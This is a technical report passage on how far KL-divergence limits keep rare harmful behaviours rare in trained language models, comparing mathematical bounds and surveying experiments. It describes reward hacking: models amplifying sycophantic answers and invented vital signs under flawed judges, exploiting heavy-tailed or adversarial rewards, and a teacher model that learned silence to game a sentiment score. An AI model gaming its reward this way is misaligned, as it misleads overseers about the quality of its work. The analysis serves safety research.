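Most scientific software can compute W, but a rough guess is also enough. *Sharp and Simple Bounds for the raw Moments* (2021) includes a short proof of an inequality by Hoorfar and Hassani:

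e^W(x) ≤ (x + y)/(1 + ln y), for any y greater than 1/e.

The two sides are equal when y = e^W(x), and then p = e·q·y. In the example, the correct y is about 292,000. A guess of 400,000 is 37% too high but still gives an upper bound of 0.0798%, less than half a percent above the true maximum.

The maximum is nearly proportional to K because W changes slowly. Cutting K from 0.01 to 0.001 nats lowers the maximum by a factor of 8.3, but it lowers Pinsker's added term by a factor of only 3.2.

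### How small K would have to be

The same inequality gives the KL limit that keeps a one-in-a-billion event below a chosen probability.

| Highest tolerable probability | Rise from 1 in a billion | Largest KL limit that guarantees it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 times | 0.000000014 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 times | 0.00000036 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 times | 0.0000059 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times | 0.000082 |
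| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times | 0.0011 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million times | 0.013 |

The limit in the first row is far looser than the one Pinsker's inequality would require, but it is still about 700,000 times stricter than 0.01 nats, which is itself strict compared with the budgets developers use for whole responses or conversations. A tenfold rise always takes about 14 × q nats, so the required limit shrinks in proportion to q. For an event that starts at one in a trillion, the limit would have to be a thousand times smaller than in the first row.

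### Reversing a recommendation

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the two-outcome formula to business decisions, where companies buy an AI system for advice and want its recommendations to change with circumstances. Park models the vendor's safety training as a limit on KL divergence from the system's usual behaviour. The "behavioural feasible set" contains every mix of recommendations within that limit.

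Suppose the system chooses between two options and normally favours one with probability p₀. To reverse its recommendation, the company has to bring that probability below one half, which takes a KL divergence of at least

½ ln(1/[4p₀(1 − p₀)]).

This comes to 0.51 nats when p₀ is 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Each time the other option becomes ten times rarer, the KL divergence needed for a reversal rises by only about 1.15 nats.

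These figures are large because a reversal requires the rare option to become the more likely one. In the 99.9% case, the other option starts at 0.1%. Raising it to 50% takes 2.76 nats, but raising it tenfold, to 1%, takes only 0.014. A KL budget nearly 200 times too small for a reversal can therefore still allow a tenfold increase, which may be bad enough if the harm is serious.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the formula to a rare behaviour that developers do want, correct answers to hard mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, training it to succeed half the time also requires at least 2.76 nats. According to the paper, such a large change violates the principle behind trust-region training, which is to keep each update small.

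Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model has to recommend either halting production or continuing while monitoring the contamination. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy. The table counts reversals only where the model had at least an even chance of choosing the cautious or ethical option without pressure.

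| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured that option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before safety and instruction training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

For the trained Llama model, reversals were less common at higher thresholds. Two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3 nats reversed under at least one kind of pressure, while none of the nine with thresholds above 1 nat reversed under any. This fits the formula, though the groups are very small.

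The thresholds for GPT and Claude are much less certain. Both chose the same option in all 50 neutral runs of every dilemma, so the estimated probability of the other option is zero and the formula gives an infinite threshold. Park instead uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for p₀, which is 92.9%, and gets a threshold of at least 0.664 nats. If the true probability of the other option were one in a billion, the threshold would be 9.67 nats, and 50 runs cannot distinguish the two cases.

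The KL budget is also hypothetical. Vendors may limit the KL divergence between two models on the same prompt, but in this experiment the model stays the same and the prompt changes. Park therefore treats the thresholds as diagnostics, not descriptions of how vendors train their systems. GPT and Claude had identical estimated thresholds, yet one reversed its recommendation 15 times and the other once. The formula gives the KL divergence that a change in behaviour requires, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular kind of pressure will produce that change.

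## How good are the bounds that divide KL by the log of the event's rarity?

The exact bound has no simple formula, so most published results use a looser one that anyone can work out on a calculator. The best known is

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

For a one-in-a-billion event, ln(1/q) is 20.7, and a KL limit of 0.01 nats gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the event's probability under the model. That is about half of Pinsker's 7.1%, but 43 times the exact maximum of 0.079%.

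The proof starts from the two-outcome inequality and separates the logarithms:

K ≥ p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)] − h(p),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This quantity is the entropy of the event, a measure of how uncertain it is whether the event will occur. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when p is one half. The middle term is never negative, so the proof drops it. It then replaces h(p) with ln 2, which leaves K ≥ p ln(1/q) − ln 2.

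Dropping the middle term introduces an error of at most a billionth of a nat here. Replacing h(p) with ln 2 loosens the bound far more. In the worst case at a KL of 0.01 nats, h(p) is 0.0065, but the proof uses 0.693. As with Pinsker's inequality, the bound is loose because it treats p as if it were near one half. It never falls below ln 2/ln(1/q), or 3.3%, even at K = 0, where the two models are identical and p is one in a billion.

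Without the ln 2, the formula is no longer an upper bound. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the exact maximum is at least K/ln(1/q) when K is no more than ln(1/q). At 0.01 nats, K/ln(1/q) is 0.048%, and the worst-case model gives the event a higher probability than that.

### A limit on lucky guesses

The formula is a special case of Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess correctly from noisy information. Suppose a sender picks one of N messages at random and a receiver tries to identify it from a noisy signal. If the signal had nothing to do with the message, the receiver would be right with probability 1/N. Let K be the average KL divergence from the real signal to one that ignores the message. Fano's inequality then limits the receiver's success rate to

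(K + ln 2) / ln N.

With a billion messages, this is the bound for a one-in-a-billion event. If the signal carries 10 nats, the receiver can be right at most 51.6% of the time.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues apply the inequality to a single pair of distributions, using a technique that they credit to Haroutunian, and solve for q instead of p:

q ≥ exp[−(K + ln 2)/p].

A developer who finds a problem in the new model could use this version to estimate the lowest rate at which the reference model must have shown it. If half of the new model's responses show some behaviour and K is at most 1 nat, at least 3.4% of the reference model's responses must have shown it. (The exact minimum is 3.5%.) But if only 1% of the new model's responses show it, this version gives a minimum of e^(−169), which is too small to be useful.

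The ln 2 matters little in the problems that mathematicians designed these bounds for. Gerchinovitz and colleagues use Haroutunian's version to prove part of Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the chance of an unusual average falls as the sample grows. For the chance that a fair coin gives more than 60% heads, the proof compares the fair coin with one that lands heads slightly more than 60% of the time. The KL divergence between them is about 0.02 nats per toss, or 20 nats for 1,000 tosses and 200 for 10,000. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to such totals makes little difference. But when a developer limits K to 0.01 nats, the constant is 69 times larger than K.

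### The same bound with other constants

Probabilists who study large systems of randomly moving particles use almost the same formula and call it the entropy inequality. The version from Sethuraman (2026), in *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics*, is

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1 + 1/q).

It has a neat proof. For any bounded function g that assigns a number to each response,

K ≥ (average of g under P) − ln(average of e^g under Q).

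Let g be ln(1 + 1/q) for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones. Its average under the new model is p ln(1 + 1/q). Under the reference model, the average of e^g is q(1 + 1/q) + (1 − q), which is exactly 2. *Non-equilibrium Fluctuations of Interacting Particle Systems* (2018) uses this choice of g and describes the inequality as classical. *Hyperbolic scaling limit of non-equilibrium fluctuations for a weakly anharmonic chain* (2019) sets g to ln(1/q) for the harmful responses instead, so that the average of e^g is 2 − q. This gives

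p ≤ (K + ln(2 − q)) / ln(1/q).

Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a version with ln(2 − q) in place of ln 2, which is useful for common events. When q is one half, the original bound is at least 100% for every K, while this one is 58% at K = 0. For a one-in-a-billion event, ln 2 and ln(2 − q) differ by less than a billionth.

They then derive a simpler formula from it:

p ≤ 0.21 + 0.79q + K/ln(1/q).

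When q is 10% and K is close to zero, this bound gives 28.9%, only one percentage point more than the formula it simplifies. For a one-in-a-billion event, however, it raises the floor from 3.3% to 21%, so at 0.01 nats it is about three times looser than Pinsker's inequality.

A version from large-deviations theory, which deals with the probabilities of very unusual averages, has a smaller constant. An appendix to *A characterization of dimension free concentration in terms of transportation inequalities* (2008) proves a result that, for a single event, comes to

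p ln(p/q) ≤ K + 1/e.

Here 1/e, or 0.37, replaces ln 2, and p stays inside the logarithm. The floor for a one-in-a-billion event falls to 2.2% but does not disappear, because 1/e is still a fixed allowance for the harmless responses. The allowance should shrink with p, since those responses actually contribute about −p to the KL divergence when p is small.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues argue that the ln 2 and ln(2 − q) bounds are essentially optimal for small q. This is right for their applications, where they say K/ln(1/q) is typically "of the order of a constant", while the extra term vanishes as q approaches zero. But when K is 0.01 nats and q is one in a billion, K/ln(1/q) is 0.05% and the extra term is 3.3%.

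### Two refinements of Pinsker's inequality

Another way to take rarity into account is to improve the factor in Pinsker's inequality, K ≥ 2(p − q)². Ordentlich and Weinberger showed in 2005 that the 2 can be replaced by

m(q) = ln[(1 − q)/q] / (1 − 2q),

which is 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion event. Since m(q) is at least ln(1/q), Gerchinovitz and colleagues obtain

p ≤ q + √(K / ln(1/q)).

At 0.01 nats this is 2.2%. For this event the added term is always 3.2 times smaller than Pinsker's, whatever K is.

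One proof of the Ordentlich–Weinberger inequality also shows why the bound remains loose. It divides the two-outcome KL divergence by (p − q)² and finds the p that minimizes this ratio. The ratio is half of a weighted average of 1/[x(1 − x)] for x between q and p, and a symmetry argument puts its minimum at p = 1 − q. The minimum is m(q), so no larger factor works for every p. But when q is one in a billion, the ratio reaches its minimum only if the event becomes almost certain, which takes 20.7 nats. In the worst case at 0.01 nats, the ratio is about 16,000, but the inequality still uses the minimum ratio, which is also about 20.7.

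The refinement also has to be applied to one event at a time. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) explains that the corresponding bound on total variation distance improves most when the "balance coefficient" is small. This coefficient measures how evenly the reference model's responses can be divided into two groups, and it is one half if an even split is possible. A language model that spreads its probability over a huge number of responses allows a nearly even split, so its total variation bound is almost the same as Pinsker's.

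Seldin gives a different refinement, credited to Marton, Samson, and Boucheron and colleagues. When p is greater than q, it implies

K ≥ (p − q)² / (2p).

This follows from the integral in the proof of Pinsker's inequality. The factor 1/[x(1 − x)] is at least 1/x, and for x between q and p that is at least 1/p. Using 1/p in place of Pinsker's 4 makes the integral at least (p − q)²/(2p). Solving for p, where Seldin solves for q, gives

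p ≤ q + √(2qK) + 2K.

For a very rare event, this bound is about 2K, which is 2% at 0.01 nats and 0.2% at 0.001 nats. The bound has no floor, but once q is far below K, making the event rarer hardly changes it. It works best when K is much smaller than q. For an event with a reference probability of 1% and a KL limit of 0.0001 nats, it gives 1.16%, compared with an exact maximum of 1.14% and a Pinsker bound of 1.71%.

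### The bounds compared

The table gives the highest probability that each bound allows for an event with probability one in a billion under the reference. "Fano-type" refers to the formula with ln 2.

| KL limit (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Ordentlich–Weinberger | Fano-type | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.24% | 3.16% | 0.69% | 3.35% | 0.0096% |
| 0.01 | 7.07% | 9.98% | 2.20% | 3.39% | 0.079% |
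| 0.1 | 22.4% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 3.83% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 79.5% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 93.0% | 31.1% | 13.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 224% | 99.998% | 69.5% | 51.6% | 51.6% |

At 10 nats, the Fano-type bound is only 0.003 percentage points too high, because the worst-case probability there is close to one half and h(p) is therefore close to ln 2. At 1 nat the bound is 38% too high, and at 0.001 nats it is 350 times too high. Below about 0.0023 nats, even Pinsker's inequality is tighter.

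A developer with a limit of several nats for a whole conversation can therefore use the Fano-type formula with little loss. With a limit near 0.01 nats, all the simple formulas so far are poor. Seldin's linear bound is the tightest below about 0.012 nats, the Ordentlich–Weinberger bound from there to 0.025 nats, and the Fano-type bound from 0.025 to about 19 nats.

### A simple bound without the floor

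A much better formula for small K comes from the inequality behind the Lambert W solution:

K ≥ p ln(p/q) − p + q.

Choose any number c greater than e. If the event has become more than c times as likely, ln(p/q) is greater than ln c, and so K is greater than p(ln c − 1). There are then only two possibilities:

p ≤ cq, or p ≤ K/(ln c − 1).

For the one-in-a-billion event, with c = 100,000 and a limit of 0.01 nats, p is at most 0.01% in the first case and 0.095% in the second. One of the two cases must hold, so p is at most 0.095%, far below the 3.4% from the Fano-type bound. The bound is tightest when c is chosen so that both cases give the same value. Here that c is about 795,000, and the resulting bound matches the exact maximum to three significant figures.

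There is also a good choice of c that requires no search. Let R = K/q and take c = R/ln R. The second case is then always the larger one, and the bound becomes

p ≤ K / (ln R − ln ln R − 1),

provided that R is greater than e. At 0.01 nats R is 10 million, the denominator is 12.3, and p is at most 0.081%. For every KL limit in the table, this formula is within 3% of the exact value. It still divides K by a logarithm, but it adds no constant to K, and so it has no floor. The Fano-type bound becomes the tighter of the two only above about 5 nats.

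The two cases also show where the logarithm comes from. KL divergence is the new model's average log likelihood ratio, so it cannot be small if a large share of the model's responses have a large ratio. The log ratio is negative for some responses, which is why the formula needs the −1. The argument resembles Markov's inequality, by which at most a tenth of a set of non-negative numbers can be ten times the average or more.

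A developer can use this without knowing q for any particular harm. Take all the responses whose likelihood ratio is greater than c and treat them as one event. The first case is impossible for this event, so these responses make up at most K/(ln c − 1) of the new model's output. At 0.01 nats, responses that have become more than 1,000 times as likely account for at most 0.17% of the output. This bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. But on a service with a billion responses a day, it still allows up to 1.7 million such responses a day.

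Birgé used a similar division into cases to improve Fano's inequality. The standard version is useless when there are two messages, because its upper bound on the success rate is at least 1. In Birgé's version, as Gerchinovitz and colleagues present it, the receiver's success rate for the hardest message is at most K/ln N or a constant, whichever is larger. The constant is 0.76 for two messages and falls towards 0.64 as N grows. This removes the ln 2 from the standard bound, but the new bound never goes below 0.64, so it can't show that a harmful event is rare.

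### How much does rarity help?

In all the bounds that divide by ln(1/q), making the event rarer lowers the bound only through the logarithm. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, lowering q by a factor of a million, from one in a billion to one in a million billion, reduces the Fano-type bound from 3.4% to 2.0% and the Ordentlich–Weinberger bound from 2.2% to 1.7%. The exact maximum falls from 0.079% to 0.039%, while Pinsker's inequality still allows 7.1%.

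Suppose a developer wants the exact bound to be one in a million and cannot reduce the KL limit below 0.01 nats. The event's probability under the reference model would have to be about 10^(−4349). That is plausible for one exact text thousands of words long, but not for a kind of behaviour. If the event's probability under the reference model is one in a billion, the developer could get the same guarantee by reducing the KL limit to 0.0000059 nats, which is about 1,700 times smaller. Extra safety training on the reference model, even if it succeeds, is therefore a very weak substitute for a smaller K.

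One advantage of the weak dependence on q is that a rough estimate of q is enough. If none of three million independent test responses is harmful, q is below one in a million with 95% confidence. At a KL of 0.01 nats, a thousand times as much testing would only halve the exact bound.

### Why "multiplicative" is the wrong word

People often call these bounds multiplicative, to distinguish them from additive ones such as Pinsker's, but they don't limit p to a fixed multiple of q. At 0.01 nats, a one-in-a-billion harm could become 795,000 times more common. A developer who hears the bound called multiplicative might reasonably expect an increase of a few times at worst.

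The logarithm divides K, not the increase in the event's probability. As q falls, the bound on p falls much more slowly, so the ratio of the bound to q keeps growing. When K is 0.01 nats, an event that starts at 1% can become at most 2.7 times as likely. The limit is about 1,570 times for an event that starts at one in a million, and 390 billion times for an event that starts at one in a million billion.

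No positive limit on K can cap this ratio for all events. Raising a small q tenfold takes only about 14q nats, and the KL needed for any other fixed multiple also shrinks in proportion to q, so it falls below any positive limit once q is small enough. Keeping p within a fixed multiple of q for every event requires a limit on the likelihood ratio itself, not on the average of its logarithm.

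## Does training under a KL limit come near the worst case?

The worst-case model uses all the KL divergence the limit allows to make the harmful event more likely, and keeps the relative proportions of all harmless responses unchanged. Training doesn't push a model toward this unless harm earns reward. Developers usually reward things like correct answers and helpful advice, and learning to give these uses up KL on changes unrelated to the event. How far p rises in practice therefore depends on the reward as well as on K and q.

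### The model that a KL penalty favours

Under a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β × K. Write r(y) for the reward of response y. If the model can represent any set of probabilities, this objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(y) to zero gives

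r(y) − β(ln[P(y)/Q(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore r(y)/β plus a constant, so

P(y) = Q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. A hard limit on K gives the same formula if it is tight enough to constrain the model, with β set so that K equals the limit.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, only the difference in their rewards determines which is more likely under the new model. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 makes one output 148 times as likely as the other, whether or not the reward is right.

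Suppose that all rewards lie within a range of width R. Z is then at least exp(lowest reward/β), so no likelihood ratio exceeds exp(R/β), and

p ≤ q × exp(R/β).

This bound really is multiplicative, but the multiple can be enormous. When R is 1 and β is 0.1, it is about 22,000, and a one-in-a-billion event can reach 0.0022%. Halving β squares the multiple, to 485 million, and the bound becomes 49%. The true maximum is lower because Z also grows as the event becomes common:

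p = q × exp(R/β) / [1 − q + q × exp(R/β)],

which is 33% for β = 0.05. The table gives this maximum for other values of β.

| β, with rewards from 0 to 1 | exp(R/β) | Highest p from 1 in a billion | KL used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 0.000015% | 0.0000006 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.0022% | 0.0002 |
| 0.0736 | 800,000 | 0.079% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 33% | 6.1 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% | 20.4 |

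A reward range of 0 to 1 is realistic. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, a method that replaces the raw score with the estimated probability that a rater would prefer the response to a reference response.

The event's probability reaches these maximums when the reward is 1 for every harmful response and 0 for every harmless one. The likelihood ratio then takes only two values, so the penalised optimum is exactly the worst-case model for its KL divergence. The row for β = 0.0736 reproduces the exact bound at 0.01 nats. An ordinary training objective can therefore produce the worst case if the reward is bad enough.

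The bound also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Suppose the reference model earns 1 on half of its responses and 0 on the rest, and β is 0.1. Take a new model that always earns 1, but produces the harmful event in a tenth of its responses, compared with one in a billion for the reference model. Its KL divergence is 2.4 nats and its penalised score is 0.76, well above the reference model's 0.5 and fairly close to the maximum of 0.93. At the maximum, the event would have a probability of two in a billion. A developer who looked only at the score would see most of the possible improvement without learning that the harm rate was 10%.

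*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reason to expect training to miss the optimum. It considers rewards that are either 0 or 1 and networks that cannot represent the optimum. It predicts that when β is small, training tends towards models that produce only a few high-scoring responses, even though the optimum would keep the reference model's variety. The prediction is qualitative, and those few responses need not be harmful.

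### Does the reward single out the event?

Most rewards also distinguish between harmless responses, which greatly reduces how much training raises the probability of harmful ones. Suppose the reference model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the harmful responses all score 1. With β at 0.1, Z is about 2,200, so the event becomes only 10 times as likely, not 22,000 times. With β at 0.05 it becomes 20 times as likely, far short of a third of all responses. Nearly all the probability that training moves goes to harmless responses, because many of them score almost as well as the harmful ones and they are much more common.

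The penalised optimum also gives an exact rule for when the event becomes more common. As 1/β rises, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) grows at a rate equal to

(average reward of harmful responses) − (average reward of harmless responses),

with both averages taken under the current model. In the example, the gap starts at 0.5. By the time β has fallen to 0.1, the average harmless response scores 0.9 and the gap is only 0.1. If harmless responses never improve, the gap stays at its full size and p heads for the worst case.

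This can happen even if the developer does not intend to reward the event. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small experiment with a model whose probabilities the researchers could calculate exactly. The reward depended on the quality of each action and not on a second trait. The researchers kept the reward the same and varied the correlation between the trait and quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A harmful behaviour that is correlated with high-scoring responses could become more common in the same way.

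Mistakes in the reward are a more direct cause. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that rate ordinary responses accurately but overrate a few rare bad ones. In one test, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. It could give either the correct answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The same model judged the answers, with instructions to reward agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the penalised optimum directly, using the equivalent of β = 0.25 in this report's notation, and the error rate rose to 37.7%. Since each question had only two possible answers, the result on each was exactly the worst case for its KL divergence from the original model.

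They also ran real training on a medical task. A small model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge rewarded completeness, including recorded vital signs. The researchers first had the judge's instructions corrected using eight of the model's ordinary notes, rated by a stronger AI model. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8% in 128 training updates. By the two-outcome formula, that rise requires a KL divergence of at least 0.33 nats. When they instead chose eight notes that included the kinds of mistake training would amplify, the share fell to 1.0%.

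Both behaviours were far more common than one in a billion, and so much easier to correct. In the trivia test, collecting every answer for labelling took more than 14,000 random draws from the original model, compared with about 450 from a distribution designed to cover the judge's errors. The number of draws needed from the original model grows roughly in proportion to 1/q. A developer would have to check about a billion ordinary responses to find one example of a one-in-a-billion harm, so a judge could overrate the harm without anyone noticing before training.

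### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward. The reference model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The system can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n is harmful, so

p ≤ nq,

however wrong the reward is. The KL divergence depends on n as well. Many papers give it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. If the reference model tosses a fair coin and the reward favours heads, for example, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overstates K by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. It is accurate when responses are so varied that the same one hardly ever appears twice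 among the n.

The table compares best-of-n with the worst case for a model that has the same KL.

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Highest p with best-of-n | Worst case at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 in a billion | 1.3% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 in a billion | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in a million | 31.5% |
| 60,000 | 10 | 60 in a million | 51.6% |

At 10 nats, the worst-case probability of a harmful response is about 8,600 times the highest that best-of-n can produce. Best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely, so the log likelihood ratio is at most ln n, or 11 when n is 60,000. K is this log ratio averaged over the model's responses, and at 10 nats it is only 1 below the maximum. Best-of-n therefore makes nearly all of the responses it returns much more likely than they were under the reference. In the worst-case model, about half of the output is harmless responses,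 each about half as likely as before, and the rest is harmful responses, each 516 million times as likely.

Penalised training behaves almost identically to best-of-n when the rewards are spread evenly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the penalised optimum with a version of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples and earns the same average reward. Their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. The danger for rare events therefore comes from rewards that are far higher for a rare event than for nearly everything else, not from the formula for the penalised optimum alone. Best-of-n is unaffected by the size of that gap because it uses only the ranking of the rewards.

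The guarantee p ≤ nq applies to best-of-n sampling itself. Beirami and colleagues mention that developers also train models to imitate best-of-n output, as Meta did with Llama 2. A model trained this way may have a small KL divergence from the real procedure and still give a rare event a probability much higher than nq.

### Rewards with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, considers rewards with no upper limit. A reward has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if such a reward has a finite average under the reference model, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some model has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

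The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, where c is a constant. It multiplies the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by one factor and those of all other responses by another, exactly as in the worst-case model. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, since the new model earns more than t with probability c/t. The cost in KL is at most about

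(c/t) × ln(1/q),

where q is the reference probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose that the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t of at least 1, so its average reward is 1.5. The probability of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% takes 0.15 nats of KL divergence and adds about 15 to the average reward. Raising the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 15, but takes only 0.0003 nats. If these high scores are mistakes, the new model may be no more useful than the reference model even though its average reward is 11 times as high. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

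A KL penalty does not prevent this however large β is, because Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward and the penalised objective has no maximum. The paper proves that if the reward has a light tail instead, its average cannot move far when K is small. If the true value of a response and the error in its reward are also independent, lowering β makes the average true value increase without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. These results concern averages, though, and a light tail does not keep a particular harm rare. A reward between 0 and 1 has the lightest possible tail, and at β = 0.05 it can still raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 33%.

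The researchers tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also tested the larger one on 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. Random sampling seldom finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that would maximize the larger model's score. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The researchers concluded that heavy tails probably did not affect these reward models, but that future rewards might have them, as financial returns do.

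Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They made the tail heavy by raising each reward's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This doesn't change how responses rank, so best-of-n would still choose the same ones. But under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

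In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward unaltered. They trained a model to find token sequences that exploit weaknesses in a reward model, an attack that can produce nonsense with very high scores. During training with a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. A reward that looks light-tailed on the reference model's responses may therefore look heavier-tailed on the responses found in training. In both experiments they used one reward model to check another, so they did not measure human judgements directly.

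KL penalties can still help with ordinary mistakes in a reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a model trained on a standard learned reward performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. This result concerns overall quality, which depends mostly on common behaviour.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues give the clearest example of training that uses a KL budget on one unusual behaviour. Their model played a teacher. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and was also the reference model. After each reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

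The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student tends to answer an empty message with an empty reply, which the sentiment program scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty messages are unlikely at first under the reference model, Mixtral, so the teacher used most of its KL budget on the first few. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, because it continues whatever pattern it sees, and staying silent used hardly any KL. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the teacher did not always stay silent, but it still used almost the whole budget on silence.

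The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the winner of each comparison and how often it won.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model and 10-nat teacher | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference model and 20-nat teacher | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

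They then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low KL per token was therefore weak evidence that the teacher had stayed close to the reference.

The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward. The failure, an awkward silence, was also mild. But the reward favoured a behaviour that was rare under the reference model, and training produced that behaviour using nearly all the available KL, much as the worst-case model does.

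#### When the reference model is too generous

Cohen and colleagues think that the reference model, Mixtral, gives silence a much higher probability than the people whose writing it learned from. Training can make a behaviour certain within 10 nats of KL divergence only if the reference model gives it a probability of at least e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that a teacher would keep saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

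The 10-nat teacher was only partly silent, which weakens the inference. If persistent silence occurred in half of its conversations, the probability of persistent silence under the reference could be as low as one in two billion.

The theoretical argument concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Every program that predicts people well has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event first occurs, and then pursues reward. Past data fit both equally well. If the variant is B bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−B) times the weight of the original, so switching to the reward-seeking behaviour takes at most about 0.69 × B nats of KL divergence. More data hardly helps, because there will always be simple events that have not happened yet.

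By this calculation, 10 nats allow about 14 extra bits and 20 nats about 29. A program that searches for high-reward behaviour would surely need more than that, so the theorem alone does not explain the silent teacher. The researchers acknowledge that real language models are not ideal imitators and that their experiment supports only parts of the argument. They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted person and asks for help when the plausible models disagree. They had no practical way to build one for language models.

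The argument matters for rare harm because every bound depends on q, the reference model's own probability of the behaviour, rather than on how often trustworthy people would do the same thing. Suppose such people would show some harmful behaviour once in a billion conversations, but the reference model shows it once in 22,000. Using the model's rate instead of the human rate raises the exact bound at 0.01 nats modestly, from 0.079% to 0.31%. The penalised optimum changes much more: if β is 0.1 and only this behaviour earns the full reward of 1, its probability after training is 50% instead of 0.0022%.

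### Do very unlikely outcomes stay very unlikely?

Cohen and colleagues state that very unlikely bad outcomes remain very unlikely under a KL limit. This is true for impossible outcomes and for extremely small limits, but it is not guaranteed at the limits they used. A limit of 10 nats allows the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to rise to 52%, and a limit of 20 nats allows it to rise to 97%.

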